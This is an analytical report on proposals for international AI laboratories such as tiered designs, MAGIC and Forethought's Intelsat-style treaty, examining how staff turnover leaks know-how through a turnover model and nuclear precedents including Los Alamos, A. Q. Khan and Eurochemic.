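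The hardest problem is that safety research often makes models more useful too. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's rankings of its answers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues published the core method in 2017. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a rival who had obtained it before then could have made every language model it trained both better aligned with people's wishes and much more useful. If a safety laboratory had discovered the method, it could not have published the safety benefit and kept the commercial one secret, because both came from the same technique.

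CFG's list of basic research has this difficulty. It includes new model designs and ways of preparing data that would make reasoning more reliable. A hospital would want these for safety, but AI companies would want them too, since customers pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes.

Ho and colleagues raise a related danger about a different institution, a Frontier AI Collaborative that would develop or buy advanced AI and share it widely. They argue that a system capable of defending against dangerous AI would probably have to be powerful and general-purpose, so anyone who obtained it or its algorithms could misuse it. They do not direct this warning at the Safety Project, but it would apply if the project moved from studying dangers to building defences. For example, a program that finds weaknesses in a power grid for engineers to repair could also help an attacker exploit them.

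Some safety work can be separated fairly well from other AI research. Chatham House expects a public laboratory to produce tests of model robustness, tools for auditing companies, and data for detecting harmful biases, none of which would do much to help someone train a larger model. When a safety method also makes models more useful, publishing it may still be the better choice, because companies are more likely to adopt a method that improves their product.

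### Three cases at the boundary

A tiered laboratory can handle research that is clearly safe or clearly dangerous. Research that falls in between is a better test of whether the laboratory could keep its tiers apart.

Suppose a lower-tier team studying how models do arithmetic discovers that they learn bad habits from certain training documents, and that removing those documents cuts the computing power needed for training by a third. CFG's design puts interpretability in the lower tier but requires SL3 protection for algorithmic improvements, so the discovery belongs in both. The laboratory would have assigned the programme to its tier after the three-month trial, long before anyone knew the result. By the time someone noticed the problem, researchers at four universities might have the details on their laptops.

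The best reply is that the laboratory should classify results as well as programmes. A small group could review papers before publication, pass most of them within a few days, and hold back only the method for choosing which documents to remove. This might work for a complicated method, but it would be less useful if a competent reader could work out the method from the explanation of the bad habits. The reviewers would also have to ask how soon others would find the same thing. If companies were likely to discover it within six months, the laboratory should probably publish, because secrecy would gain little and would keep universities from learning something important about how models work.

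Suppose a researcher spends four years in the upper tier and then joins an open programme with university partners. She leaves her files behind, but she still knows which approaches worked. When a doctoral student describes a plan that the upper tier tried and abandoned, she can either reveal a secret by warning him or let him waste a year. He may learn something even from her lack of enthusiasm. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted regarded casual conversations as a major risk that technical controls cannot remove. Such moves would be routine, because every upper-tier programme would end after five to seven years and its staff would need other work.

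The laboratory could make her wait before she moved, or put her on a subject far from her old one. A wait would help most with algorithmic secrets, because they age quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A secret that halves the computing power needed for training is worth roughly eight months of ordinary progress, so a year's wait would use up most of its value. Her tacit knowledge would last longer, but the open programme would gain from it, and spreading such knowledge is one reason to have a public laboratory. Keeping upper-tier staff there permanently would protect more secrets, but it would also discourage good researchers from entering a tier where they could not publish and from which they could never return to open research.

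In the last case, the laboratory publishes a method that looks harmless, and a year later someone shows that it makes models much better at designing viruses. The laboratory can move the subject to the upper tier, but readers will already know the method, and withdrawing the paper would draw attention to it. If the laboratory had also published a model's weights, it could not find all the copies.

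Late classification can still help, because a paper rarely describes the whole method. The laboratory could withhold the improved version, the full training code and the results from larger models. Its risk unit could warn governments and the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. CFG proposes written plans, made in advance, that state which new capabilities trigger tighter controls. The laboratory could add a rule that it publishes a paper some months before the code, to give outsiders time to spot dangers. The university partners would be harder to deal with, because they helped invent the method and could continue on their own even if the laboratory took over the follow-up work and excluded them.

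## Proposals for one closed international AI project

A closed project keeps all its frontier research inside, so it avoids most of the decisions a tiered laboratory has to keep making about which results its staff may share. Its supporters would copy CERN's ownership by many countries but drop its duty to publish and its visiting researchers. Most of them also want governments to ban frontier work elsewhere.

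The investor Ian Hogarth helped start this discussion with an essay in the Financial Times in April 2023. According to Longreads' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), he urged AI companies to collaborate rather than compete, spend more on preventing catastrophe and accept some government oversight. A detailed plan for a single project followed six months later.

### The Multinational AGI Consortium

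In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that governments create one laboratory by treaty and ban advanced AI development everywhere else. The United States and China could lead the founding group, but other countries would need an early and credible promise that they could join. *Taking control* (2023) describes the same institution, which would hire researchers from around the world and put them through security clearance.

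Governments would enforce the ban by limiting computing power. Cloud companies, which already record how much computing power their customers use, would have to block any training run that required more than 10²⁴ calculations. Member countries would also track advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that did not join or broke the rules.

Better methods would weaken this limit. If the computing power needed for a given result kept halving about every eight months, as in the estimate cited earlier, a developer who stayed just under the limit could do 64 times as much after four years. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower the limit over time. Know-how would still matter under a ban on large training runs, because every improvement that reached outsiders would let them do more without breaking the law.

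MAGIC would release little of its research, partly because its work on AI that people can understand and control might also reveal how to get the same performance from a smaller model. Anyone who learned the method could apply it to the largest models and make them much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues propose vetting research thoroughly before sharing it with other scientists, including those in member countries. They expect the first products to be scientific advances from specialised AI, such as new medical treatments. All members would receive these after safety checks, but little of the know-how behind them.

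Researchers on the project would have to pass background checks, accept monitoring of their private lives and see only the parts of the project that their work required. They could go to prison for revealing classified information, and non-compete clauses would stop them from joining similar AI projects after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say how long researchers would stay or how they would earn a living once they could no longer work in their field.

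Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. The US military hid the project's nature from 1942 to 1946, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The military kept the secret from the public but not from the Soviet Union, which had spies at Los Alamos. A closed AI project would have to do better, because it most needs to stop foreign intelligence agencies. Another proposal, which PYMNTS describes, is to use Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous germs, as a guide to running a joint AI laboratory and preventing leaks.

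The Baruch Plan of 1946 may be a better precedent for such projects than CERN. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a plan for another international laboratory, cites CERN as an inspiration but calls the Baruch Plan a better one. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, and it would have put a single international organisation in charge of developing nuclear energy and nuclear weapons. MAGIC would likewise take on the most dangerous work in its field, whereas CERN's founders excluded such work. The Baruch Plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

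### Intelsat and a draft treaty

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses a commercial project as its precedent rather than a scientific or military one. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI, chose it because it expects people to use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5 percent under the first agreements. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percent of the votes from other members, so at least some European members had to agree.

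Members also had free access to all of Intelsat's inventions, technical data and information. Forethought counts access to the technology as one of the two main benefits for European governments, along with a say in how the system was run. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade while its members learned how the technology worked. In the 1980s, regional systems, including a European one, began to compete with it. Forethought does not trace how much the shared data helped these competitors, but the case shows that one organization can dominate the operation of a technology while sharing knowledge of how it works.

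In January 2026, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* turned this precedent into a draft treaty. Its author calls the proposal a best guess that is almost certainly wrong in its details. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, and the other eight founders would have 15 percent between them. Taiwan would not be a founder, partly to make it easier for China to join later.

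Members would need the project's permission for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, a limit 1,000 times higher than MAGIC's. They would also have to accept checks that they were not building a model able to automate much of AI research. Non-members that obeyed the limit would get a share of the profits, cheap access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Non-members that did not obey it would lose all AI-related trade with members.

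The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the development, and it would own the resulting models and methods. Releasing a model's weights would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Members would receive profits, influence and the right to buy advanced chips, but the draft treaty leaves out the free access to technical data that Intelsat provided. The 2025 report had suggested giving a small group of founders full access to the technology and everyone else less.

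The draft treaty has no clause on staff. The company that won the contract would presumably set the length of employment contracts and the rules for people who leave, and most of the know-how would stay at that company. South Korea could own part of the project for ten years and still have no engineer at home who had worked on one of its training runs.

### Hassabis and the final steps

Hassabis has been much less specific. At Davos in January 2026, in remarks New Savanna quotes from Robert Wright's newsletter, he spoke of "setting up an international CERN equivalent for AI". He imagined the best minds in the world taking the last steps to AGI together, carefully and scientifically, with philosophers, social scientists and economists helping to decide what people want from the technology. He did not say whether the laboratory would publish its work or how long anyone would stay. But if all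 the best minds moved there, the laboratory would concentrate tacit knowledge even if it published every result, because other organisations would lose their best teachers.

He also said that a pause would be no use unless the whole world agreed to some minimum standards. Wright noted that this condition makes it easy for the head of an AI company to support a pause, since nobody expects all the others to agree soon.

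*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (Hassabis, July 2026) makes a more modest proposal and does not mention CERN. The United States would set up a standards body, funded mostly by industry, to test frontier models before release. Developers would be encouraged to vet important staff and strengthen their security, and the body could coordinate a slowdown among them if the danger became serious enough. Know-how would stay where it is, since each company would keep its researchers and secrets, and any organisation able to build a frontier model could still join the group.

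The more modest plan may reflect a shortage of time. According to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, published in October 2026, Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years. He has also stopped running Google DeepMind and become its chair and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Intelsat's founders took two years to get from an American law to a signed agreement, and another five to cover the globe. Forethought considers that fast for an international organisation. The Americans, in a hurry, negotiated with only a few allies and left the hardest questions for later.

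### The case for containment

One argument for a single project is that risk grows with the number of organisations that can build dangerous AI, because any of them might misuse it, have it stolen or make a serious mistake. If six developers each had an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 11 percent. A single project with the same 2 percent risk would be much safer than the six together.

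These numbers are invented, but they help show what the argument depends on. A single project would attract more spies than any one company does now, and its mistakes might be larger. In this example, it would still be the safer choice if its risk of disaster were 10 percent, but not if it were 15 percent. The six developers' risks are also unlikely to be independent, because the developers use similar methods and could all make the same mistake. This overlap lowers the chance of at least one disaster among them, which shrinks the single project's advantage.

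The argument also concerns speed, because a developer with close rivals has a reason to keep going when a test gives a worrying result. One World Trust's *AI global governance* describes a race between companies and another between states, and calls this the worst possible environment for developing high-risk products. It mentions *A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group Control AI, among the plans proposed in response. MAGIC would first try to build models no more capable than existing ones but provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more capable, and if not, it would stop and wait for new ideas. Forethought thinks that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable once AI was rapidly improving itself.

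Much frontier know-how has already spread too far to contain, so the project could contain mainly what its own staff discovered after it opened. The ban on large training runs would do more in the long term, because outsiders could no longer practise and their skills might fade. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the skills of weapons designers could fade in this way. Until then, many people would know how to build a frontier model but would not be allowed to.

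### A closed project without a ban

Most of this argument depends on the ban. Without it, a closed laboratory that caught up with the six companies in Stanford HAI's top tier would be a seventh competitor. It would hire experienced people from the others, share nothing with outsiders and give its rivals another reason to hurry. It could not safely pause, because the six companies would carry on. Frontier know-how would spread to one more organisation, but universities and smaller companies would learn less from it than from an open laboratory a year behind.

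If the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal obeyed a treaty ban and China stayed outside it, American companies would stop competing with one another but Chinese companies could continue. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the frontier, so even a short pause might erase most of the project's lead.

Forethought proposes to increase the project's lead by paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that the project could slow down later. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI forward, but thinks more control over the final stages is worth it. Still, speeding up AGI is an odd result for a proposal meant to reduce racing. China might also respond by spending more on its own programme, especially if it believed that the United States would control the joint one. Forethought hopes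 that profits and trade would persuade countries outside the project to stop their own frontier training. It also imagines political leaders who already think AGI is close and might accept terms they would refuse today.

### Who would control it

A project that kept frontier know-how to itself would be extremely powerful. Under Forethought's voting rules, the United States could settle most questions alone. Forethought lists concentration of power among its main doubts about the plan and suggests several safeguards. Six of the nine founders would have to agree to major decisions, so the United States would need to persuade at least five others. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and every founding country's leaders would have access to switches for shutting down the data centres.

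Forethought also argues that a group of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy. Each country would fear domination by the others and insist on checks. Few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. The point about the median leader holds only for major decisions, where the founders have roughly equal weight. In other decisions, one country has 52 percent of the votes, so it always casts the median vote.

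The safeguards also protect machines and files better than they protect know-how. Half the computing power would be in the United States, and the company doing the work would quite possibly be American. If a future president broke the treaty, the other founders could shut down the data centres and refuse to unlock the model weights. But the engineers, many of them living in California, would still know how to build the next model. The president would need other chips, but the American government is better placed than most to get them.

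Hausenloy and colleagues reply that power is already concentrated in a few companies that make the important decisions, and that most countries have no say in them, so even a small role in MAGIC would be an improvement. Forethought similarly argues that a project run by the American government alone would have fewer checks on it than a joint one. Both replies depend on what the joint project is compared with. Forethought concedes that it would probably concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would, so a reader who thinks governments can regulate those companies has less reason to accept the risk.

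### Members who want their researchers back

Governments that pay for a laboratory usually expect to gain some expertise from it, as European countries did from Intelsat. MAGIC's non-compete clauses would prevent this. A government might send ten of its best AI researchers, lose them for eight years, and then be unable to employ them on similar work when they returned. It would also have fewer people able to judge whether the project's managers were telling the truth.

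Hausenloy and colleagues think that countries would join anyway, for the economic benefits and a safer world. They propose choosing researchers by expertise, security checks and conflicts of interest, with as much international representation as possible. This might satisfy a country with no AI industry to lose, but seems less likely to satisfy the countries whose researchers the project most needs. Those countries would have some bargaining power. Forethought suggests that America's allies could threaten to bar their citizens from working on American AI projects unless the United States agreed to a joint one. They could repeat the threat after joining to demand places for their own engineers and the right to bring them home.

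The project could drop the non-compete clauses and let people return home. If 100 of its 1,000 researchers left each year and returned in equal numbers to twenty countries, each country would have fifty of them after a decade. The government without a model hired the same number in the earlier example. As long as the ban held, they could teach, advise ministries and work on smaller models. If the ban failed, each of the twenty countries could use them to start a frontier developer, provided it could get chips.

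More members would also mean more ways for secrets to leak. Every government would want officials to inspect the project, and any official could be careless, bribed or loyal to someone else. Forethought accepts that a joint project would be harder to secure than a purely American one. It chose five of its nine proposed founders partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. Dividing the encrypted weights among the founders would also help, since a piece stolen from one would be unusable on its own. But the computers need the complete model while it is running, and dividing the weights would not protect what engineers learn from working on the project.

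Hausenloy and colleagues propose letting many countries take part in the ban but few in the most advanced research. This should reduce leaks, but it would make membership less attractive because most members would have even less know-how to bring home. Intelsat had a mild version of this problem. American export rules made it hard for the organisation to get technical information from military satellite programmes, even though the United States was its largest member.

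Keeping the work in one place could also slow the research. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that several groups with different ideas would probably make faster progress on safety, and that researchers do not all need to move to one site. They would consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. That would restore some variety and perhaps let researchers stay in their own countries, but every extra site would need the same guards, clearances and isolated computers.

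The table compares MAGIC with one open and one tiered design from the earlier sections.

| | Publication | Staff movement | Members' access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open: CLAIRE | Probably most results, since the research stops short of commercial products | Scientists rotate through the hub and return to their home institutions | Researchers from existing laboratories use the hub's computers |
| Tiered: CFG | Lower tier publishes its main results or licenses them; upper tier keeps most of its work secret | Outside partners keep their employers; no contract lengths for in-house teams | Full members can use upper-tier models; partial members take part only in lower-security work |
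| Closed: MAGIC | Only results that pass a safety check | Non-compete clauses bar leavers from similar projects; no contract lengths | All members share the benefits; few take part in the most advanced research |

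## Whether departing staff take the know-how with them

Even a closed project loses staff who resign, retire, or go home because their governments want them back. How much know-how leaves with them depends on how many go each year, how much of the secured work they know, and how soon that knowledge goes out of date.

### A model of turnover

If a laboratory has S staff who stay for an average of T years, S/T of them leave each year once it has stopped growing. A laboratory with 3,000 staff therefore loses 600 people a year if they stay for five years, and 150 if they stay for twenty. Losing 600 a year would help an open laboratory spread know-how, since each of them takes skills to another employer, but it would be a concern for a laboratory with secrets.

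Suppose a fifth of the people who leave know secured work, and the value of what they know halves each year. With five-year stays, 120 such people leave annually. Someone who left a year ago counts as half a person who has just left, and someone who left two years ago counts as a quarter. Because people leave throughout the year, the total is 120 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 173. Together, former staff would then know as much as 173 people who had just left. With twenty-year stays, the figure is 43.

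These inputs are illustrative. The table shows what happens to the five-year case when one of them changes.

| Change | Equivalent number of fully current outsiders |
|---|---|
| None | 173 |
| Staff stay for twenty years | 43 |
| One leaver in twenty knows secured work | 43 |
| Half of leavers know secured work | 433 |
| Value halves every eight months | 115 |
| Value halves every five years | 866 |

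Because the model multiplies its inputs, doubling the share of leavers who know secured work has the same effect as doubling the number of leavers. The result therefore depends most on the two inputs that could vary most, the share of leavers with access to secured work and the speed at which knowledge ages. A laboratory can decide who has access but has little control over how fast the field moves. The earlier estimate of eight months is for the pace at which training methods improve, so it suits algorithmic secrets. Five years is a guess for tacit knowledge, which should last longer.

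The model also treats all leavers as equally well informed, although someone who has stayed for twenty years has usually learned more than someone who stayed for five. If know-how grew in proportion to time served and kept its value, the length of stay would not affect the outflow: 600 people leaving each year with five years' experience would take the same 3,000 years of experience as 150 people leaving with twenty. But if know-how loses half its value every year, someone leaving after twenty years has little more useful knowledge than someone leaving after five, and the longer stays cut the outflow by about three-quarters. Long contracts should therefore protect algorithmic secrets, which go out of date quickly, better than longer-lasting tacit knowledge.

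The number of staff who leave is a poor measure of the loss of a secret that fits on a page, because the first person to tell a rival gives it away and the other 172 add nothing. Numbers matter more for tacit knowledge, because a rival needs a group of people who have done most of the job between them.

### What the British took home from Los Alamos

British scientists helped design the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, and some of them, including Rudolf Peierls and Klaus Fuchs, played central roles. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then ended the collaboration. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that the British had agreed to leave their written records behind. When Britain started its own project in 1947, former members of the mission helped write a working manual from memory, hoping to copy the American plutonium bomb without repeating all the work. Fuchs remembered the most because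 he had been spying for the Soviet Union, and he had also taken some papers.

The manual recovered much of what the lost documents had contained. Its writers could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but they had large gaps in practical skill. Although more than twenty of them had been spread across the laboratory's divisions, none had worked on certain parts of the job. For example, they did not know how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. The British also had to repeat experiments whose detailed results were still at Los Alamos.

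Britain needed far more people than it expected. In 1944, planners imagined a research establishment with fewer than 400 staff for both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952, the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. Some of the delay had little to do with know-how. Other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled people, and Britain had less to spend on producing plutonium. The team also changed the design, partly for safety, so the bomb it tested in October 1952 was not an exact copy.

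MacKenzie's dates allow a rough comparison with other countries.

| Country | Start of development to first test | Know-how from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | Detailed documents from Fuchs, but no staff |
| United Kingdom | 1947–1952 | Former Los Alamos staff and a manual written from memory |
| France | 1955–1960 | No known help with weapon design |
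| China | About 1955–1964 | Limited Soviet help with weapon design |

The table is probably misleading in suggesting that documents are worth more than people and that having neither causes no delay, because the countries also differed in money, industry and political support. Stalin, for example, gave the Soviet project enormous priority. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, said Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work. When he asked for 70 people to staff the first design centre, someone questioned why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number.

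The British case offers little evidence that returning staff can quickly recreate a large laboratory. It also does not suggest that missing skills are an absolute barrier, since all the first tests in foreign programmes seem to have succeeded. MacKenzie accepts their apparent success as evidence against the strongest claims for tacit knowledge.

According to Dennis, the designers at Lawrence Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. They had chosen new designs and materials, so the failures reflect ambition as well as inexperience. Dennis also says that American laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer with good judgement, and that only fifty people had reached this level at the height of the Cold War. If training a frontier model requires a similar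 apprenticeship, a visitor on a five-year contract would leave with only part of the skill. The apprenticeship may be shorter in AI, where researchers can run many small experiments in a week.

### A translator at Urenco

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, is the best-known example of a single employee taking sensitive technology home. Urenco, a joint British, Dutch and German venture, enriches uranium in gas centrifuges whose designs are among the world's most closely guarded. Khan joined FDO, a Dutch subcontractor, in May 1972 (Carnegie Endowment, 2005), and visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week.

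Nonproarchive's *Part 1* (2021) summarises a British government file on what happened next. FDO hired Khan to work on classified documents, and after a misunderstanding he received secret ones from the centrifuge project. His access needed approval from a joint commission of the three countries, but a Dutch security officer failed to inform it. Khan spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge. FDO let him take documents home, where his wife helped translate them.

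According to the file, there were no grounds to believe that Khan was collecting information for Pakistan between 1972 and 1974. Nonproarchive suggests that India's nuclear test in 1974 may have changed his intentions, but warns that one file cannot settle the question. By 1975, concerns about him had led to his removal from the centrifuge work. He left for Pakistan that year and did not return to his job. It later emerged that he had asked colleagues to photograph drawings for him.

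It is still unclear how much written material he took. Argos (2004), a Dutch radio programme, obtained a secret official report from July 1979, which concluded that he could have gathered all the centrifuge knowledge held at FDO. He might also have seen drawings of the most modern machine of the time. The public report to the Dutch parliament did not mention that machine, according to the Dutch nuclear energy website Kernenergie in Nederland. An AI laboratory could find it just as hard to establish what a former employee knew, and its members might be just as unwilling to publish the answer.

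Khan had also spent more than three years working with people who understood centrifuges. From Pakistan, he wrote to former colleagues and contractors, sometimes through intermediaries, to ask for more information, much as Collins's laser builders had telephoned laboratories with working lasers. A rule about what employees may carry out of the building does not prevent such requests.

Pakistan also needed equipment. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* cites a Dutch official who said Khan had compiled a complete list of the plant's suppliers and subcontractors. Pakistan used the list to buy parts through dummy companies. It bought electrical inverters and 6,200 steel tubes, among other things, and the tubes were probably for centrifuges, according to Nonproarchive. Knowing whom to buy from may have saved Pakistan as much time as some of the drawings did.

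Pakistan also had foreign help. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) reports that China provided enrichment technology in the early 1980s and that its technicians stayed until the plant was fully operational. Kroenig dates Pakistan's first assembled weapon to 1990, fifteen years after Khan went home. China had reportedly supplied a proven weapon design too, but American officials told reporters that Pakistan still needed several years to master it. Khan's know-how was therefore only one of several things Pakistan needed, and we cannot tell how long the weapon would have taken without him. An early study for the US Atomic Energy Commission had found that a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant, but would need outside help to do it quickly (National Security Archive, *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*).

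Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reports that international inspectors later found centrifuge programmes in Iran and Libya based on Urenco's designs. Many of Iran's machines became unbalanced and destroyed themselves because, as Physics Today explains, technicians had assembled them with bare hands, leaving tiny amounts of sweat on the parts. Iran's engineers worked this out by trial and error, probably losing a few weeks. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the complete weapons system Khan apparently promised. What a country could do with much the same know-how depended heavily on the engineers it already had.

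### Eurochemic's trainees

Unlike the joint enterprise in Khan's case, which lost know-how it wanted to keep, the joint company Eurochemic shared its know-how on purpose. Thirteen European governments founded it in December 1957 to develop reprocessing, which recovers uranium and plutonium from used reactor fuel. According to Eurochemic's own website, Europe then had only two modest reprocessing plants, one in Britain and one in France.

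Eurochemic built a plant at Mol, Belgium, that treated about 220 tons of fuel from its members' reactors between 1966 and 1974, according to a company report hosted by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre. *European Company for the Chemical Processing of Irradiated Fuels*, from the Historical Archives of the European Union, says Eurochemic trained many specialists and helped advanced Western European countries share the technology. *EUROCHEMIC 1956-90*, from the OECD NEA, calls this training one of the company's main achievements.

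Eurochemic's member countries openly gained both documents and tacit knowledge, because specialists could read research reports and learn at a working plant. But a country that wanted its own reprocessing industry still had to pay for a factory, find enough fuel to keep it running and obtain political approval. The available histories do not record how many of Eurochemic's trainees went on to work in national plants, so it is unclear from them how much the training helped those plants.

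The joint company's founders hoped it would become the centre of a European industry, but it did not. Its plant was small and competed with its members' national projects, so it stopped reprocessing for economic reasons. A CERN for AI could have the same problem. A government might send engineers to the joint laboratory, bring them back to a national company and then prefer to spend its money on that company. The laboratory would then lose some of its funding because it had succeeded in spreading know-how.

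### Statistical studies of nuclear assistance

Political scientists have studied whether nuclear assistance generally helps countries acquire weapons. Kroenig used yearly data on countries from 1945 to 2000. He classed assistance as sensitive if it involved helping to design or build weapons, supplying a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helping to build plants that could produce such material. Twelve countries received sensitive assistance.

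Kroenig then used a hazard model, which estimates how different factors change the chance that a country without nuclear weapons will acquire them in a given year. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries and other factors, he found that sensitive assistance raised this chance by 711 percent, or about eightfold. Among the 18 countries with active weapons programmes, the increase was 338 percent. When he compared recipients with similar non-recipients, it was more than 1,200 percent. The finding held when he removed China, Israel and Pakistan from the data one at a time.

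These percentages are less precise than they look, because only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period and only three of those had received sensitive assistance. The standard error for the 711 percent estimate implies a 95 percent confidence interval from just over 2 times to 28 times the original chance. For countries with active programmes, the interval runs from almost no effect to about 17 times the original chance.

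A supplier may also choose to help a country because that country already wants a bomb. Kroenig's comparison of similar countries accounts for differences in wealth and security, but it cannot fully account for governments' private intentions. The estimate is smaller among countries with active programmes, which is consistent with this concern, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

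His results bear more on designs, materials and factories than on departing staff. He excluded scientific exchanges from sensitive assistance, and his list of recipients includes neither Britain nor the Soviet Union. It names France and China as Pakistan's suppliers but leaves out the technology Khan took from Urenco, because no government had permitted it. The model also estimates a much larger effect for industrial capacity than for assistance. A country that made steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity was about 31 times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons as a less industrial country. Know-how seems to have been most useful to countries that could already build things.

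In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they also faced security threats. He concluded that even training nuclear scientists made weapons more likely to spread.

This finding is controversial. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) finds much less cause for worry. Kroenig, who had left training out of his own measure, was one of four scholars who responded to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). The disagreement may come partly from the difference between relative and absolute risk. If a country has a 0.1 percent chance of acquiring a bomb each year,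 even an eightfold increase raises it only to 0.8 percent. Peaceful assistance could therefore raise the risk even if most recipients never build a weapon.

Some historical evidence supports Fuhrmann's point about training. Physics Today reports that countries with successful weapons programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work, but sent their own scientists abroad and brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them later led South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. Most of the country's foreign training concerned peaceful technology, but its scientists were able to apply that training to weapons.

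After the Cold War, the United States worried that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would move to hostile countries. It paid much less attention to foreigners who came to Russia for training, including hundreds of Iranians. A CERN for AI that watched only for defectors would make the same mistake, because researchers would go home trained when their rotations ended.

### How AI differs from nuclear technology

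Khan's centrifuge designs were still useful almost thirty years after he left the Netherlands. The advantage from a new training method usually disappears much sooner, as rivals discover it or find something better. In the turnover model, departures leave the equivalent of about 115 fully current outsiders when knowledge loses half its value every eight months, but would leave about 3,460 if that took twenty years. A method can remain in use after it stops giving anyone an advantage, though, and developers still build on the Transformer.

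Khan had to obtain centrifuge drawings and then find people who could turn them into machines, whereas a stolen training program can run on another computer. A laboratory can record file transfers and block most of them, which it cannot do with what its staff remember. If these controls fail, a rival needs less tacit knowledge to repeat a training run than Pakistan needed to copy a centrifuge, but it would still need skilled staff to build the next model.

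The need for chips helps the laboratory limit the spread of its know-how, since most new employers cannot afford a large enough cluster. If only a tenth of the 173 outsiders in the model joined an organisation with enough chips, about 17 would be able to use their know-how at the frontier. Even 17 might matter a great deal if they had complementary skills and joined the same company.

The scarcity of chips affects where know-how can be used, too. Pakistan had to build an enrichment industry, but several AI companies already have large clusters and experienced staff, so they could use a departing researcher's knowledge within weeks. Leaks from a secure laboratory might therefore help existing frontier developers catch up with one another without creating new ones. A member government with its own cluster would be an exception, because it could use returning staff to start a frontier developer.

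### What limits on leavers would cost

Long contracts reduce the number of people who leave, but staff can still resign, and will if the laboratory doesn't offer good pay, interesting work and reasonable prospects. Long contracts also give fewer people the chance to learn. In a laboratory of 3,000, extending the average stay from five years to twenty reduces the number of openings from 600 a year to 150. Small member countries might wait years to send a second researcher, and universities would get fewer experienced people back. The prospect of a career without publishing would also put off some researchers, as it would in the upper tier of a tiered laboratory.

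Compartments reduce the share of leavers who know secured work. In the model, cutting this share from one in five to one in twenty has the same effect as making everyone stay four times as long. The British experience suggests that compartments can slow a recipient down, since even twenty people from different divisions had not seen enough to fill all the gaps. But some jobs require access to more than one compartment. Khan learned a great deal because translating documents gave him a reason to read them, and an engineer who repairs failed training runs might need to know several teams' secrets. Compartments would also make it harder for researchers to learn from colleagues, which is one of the main reasons to join a leading laboratory.

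Paid waiting periods, like a wait between the tiers of a tiered laboratory, let knowledge age before anyone uses it elsewhere. The turnover model gives an idea of how much a year's wait would achieve:

| How quickly value halves | Outsiders with no wait | Outsiders with a one-year wait | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every eight months | 115 | 41 | 65% |
| Every year | 173 | 87 | 50% |
| Every five years | 866 | 754 | 13% |

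If each of the 120 leavers with secured knowledge cost €300,000 for a year's wait, the laboratory would pay €36 million annually, a small sum for a project that costs billions. The wait would be harder on researchers, whose skills could go out of date during a year away from the field. Someone on a two-year fellowship would wait one year for every two worked. The laboratory might have to pay much higher salaries to attract people who could join a company with no such rule.

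A waiting period also works only if a court will enforce it. California, where several leading AI companies are based, generally does not enforce non-compete clauses, so a contract that is enforceable in Geneva might not stop a researcher from joining a competitor in San Francisco. Even during an enforced waiting period, a researcher can pass on know-how informally by answering a friend's question.

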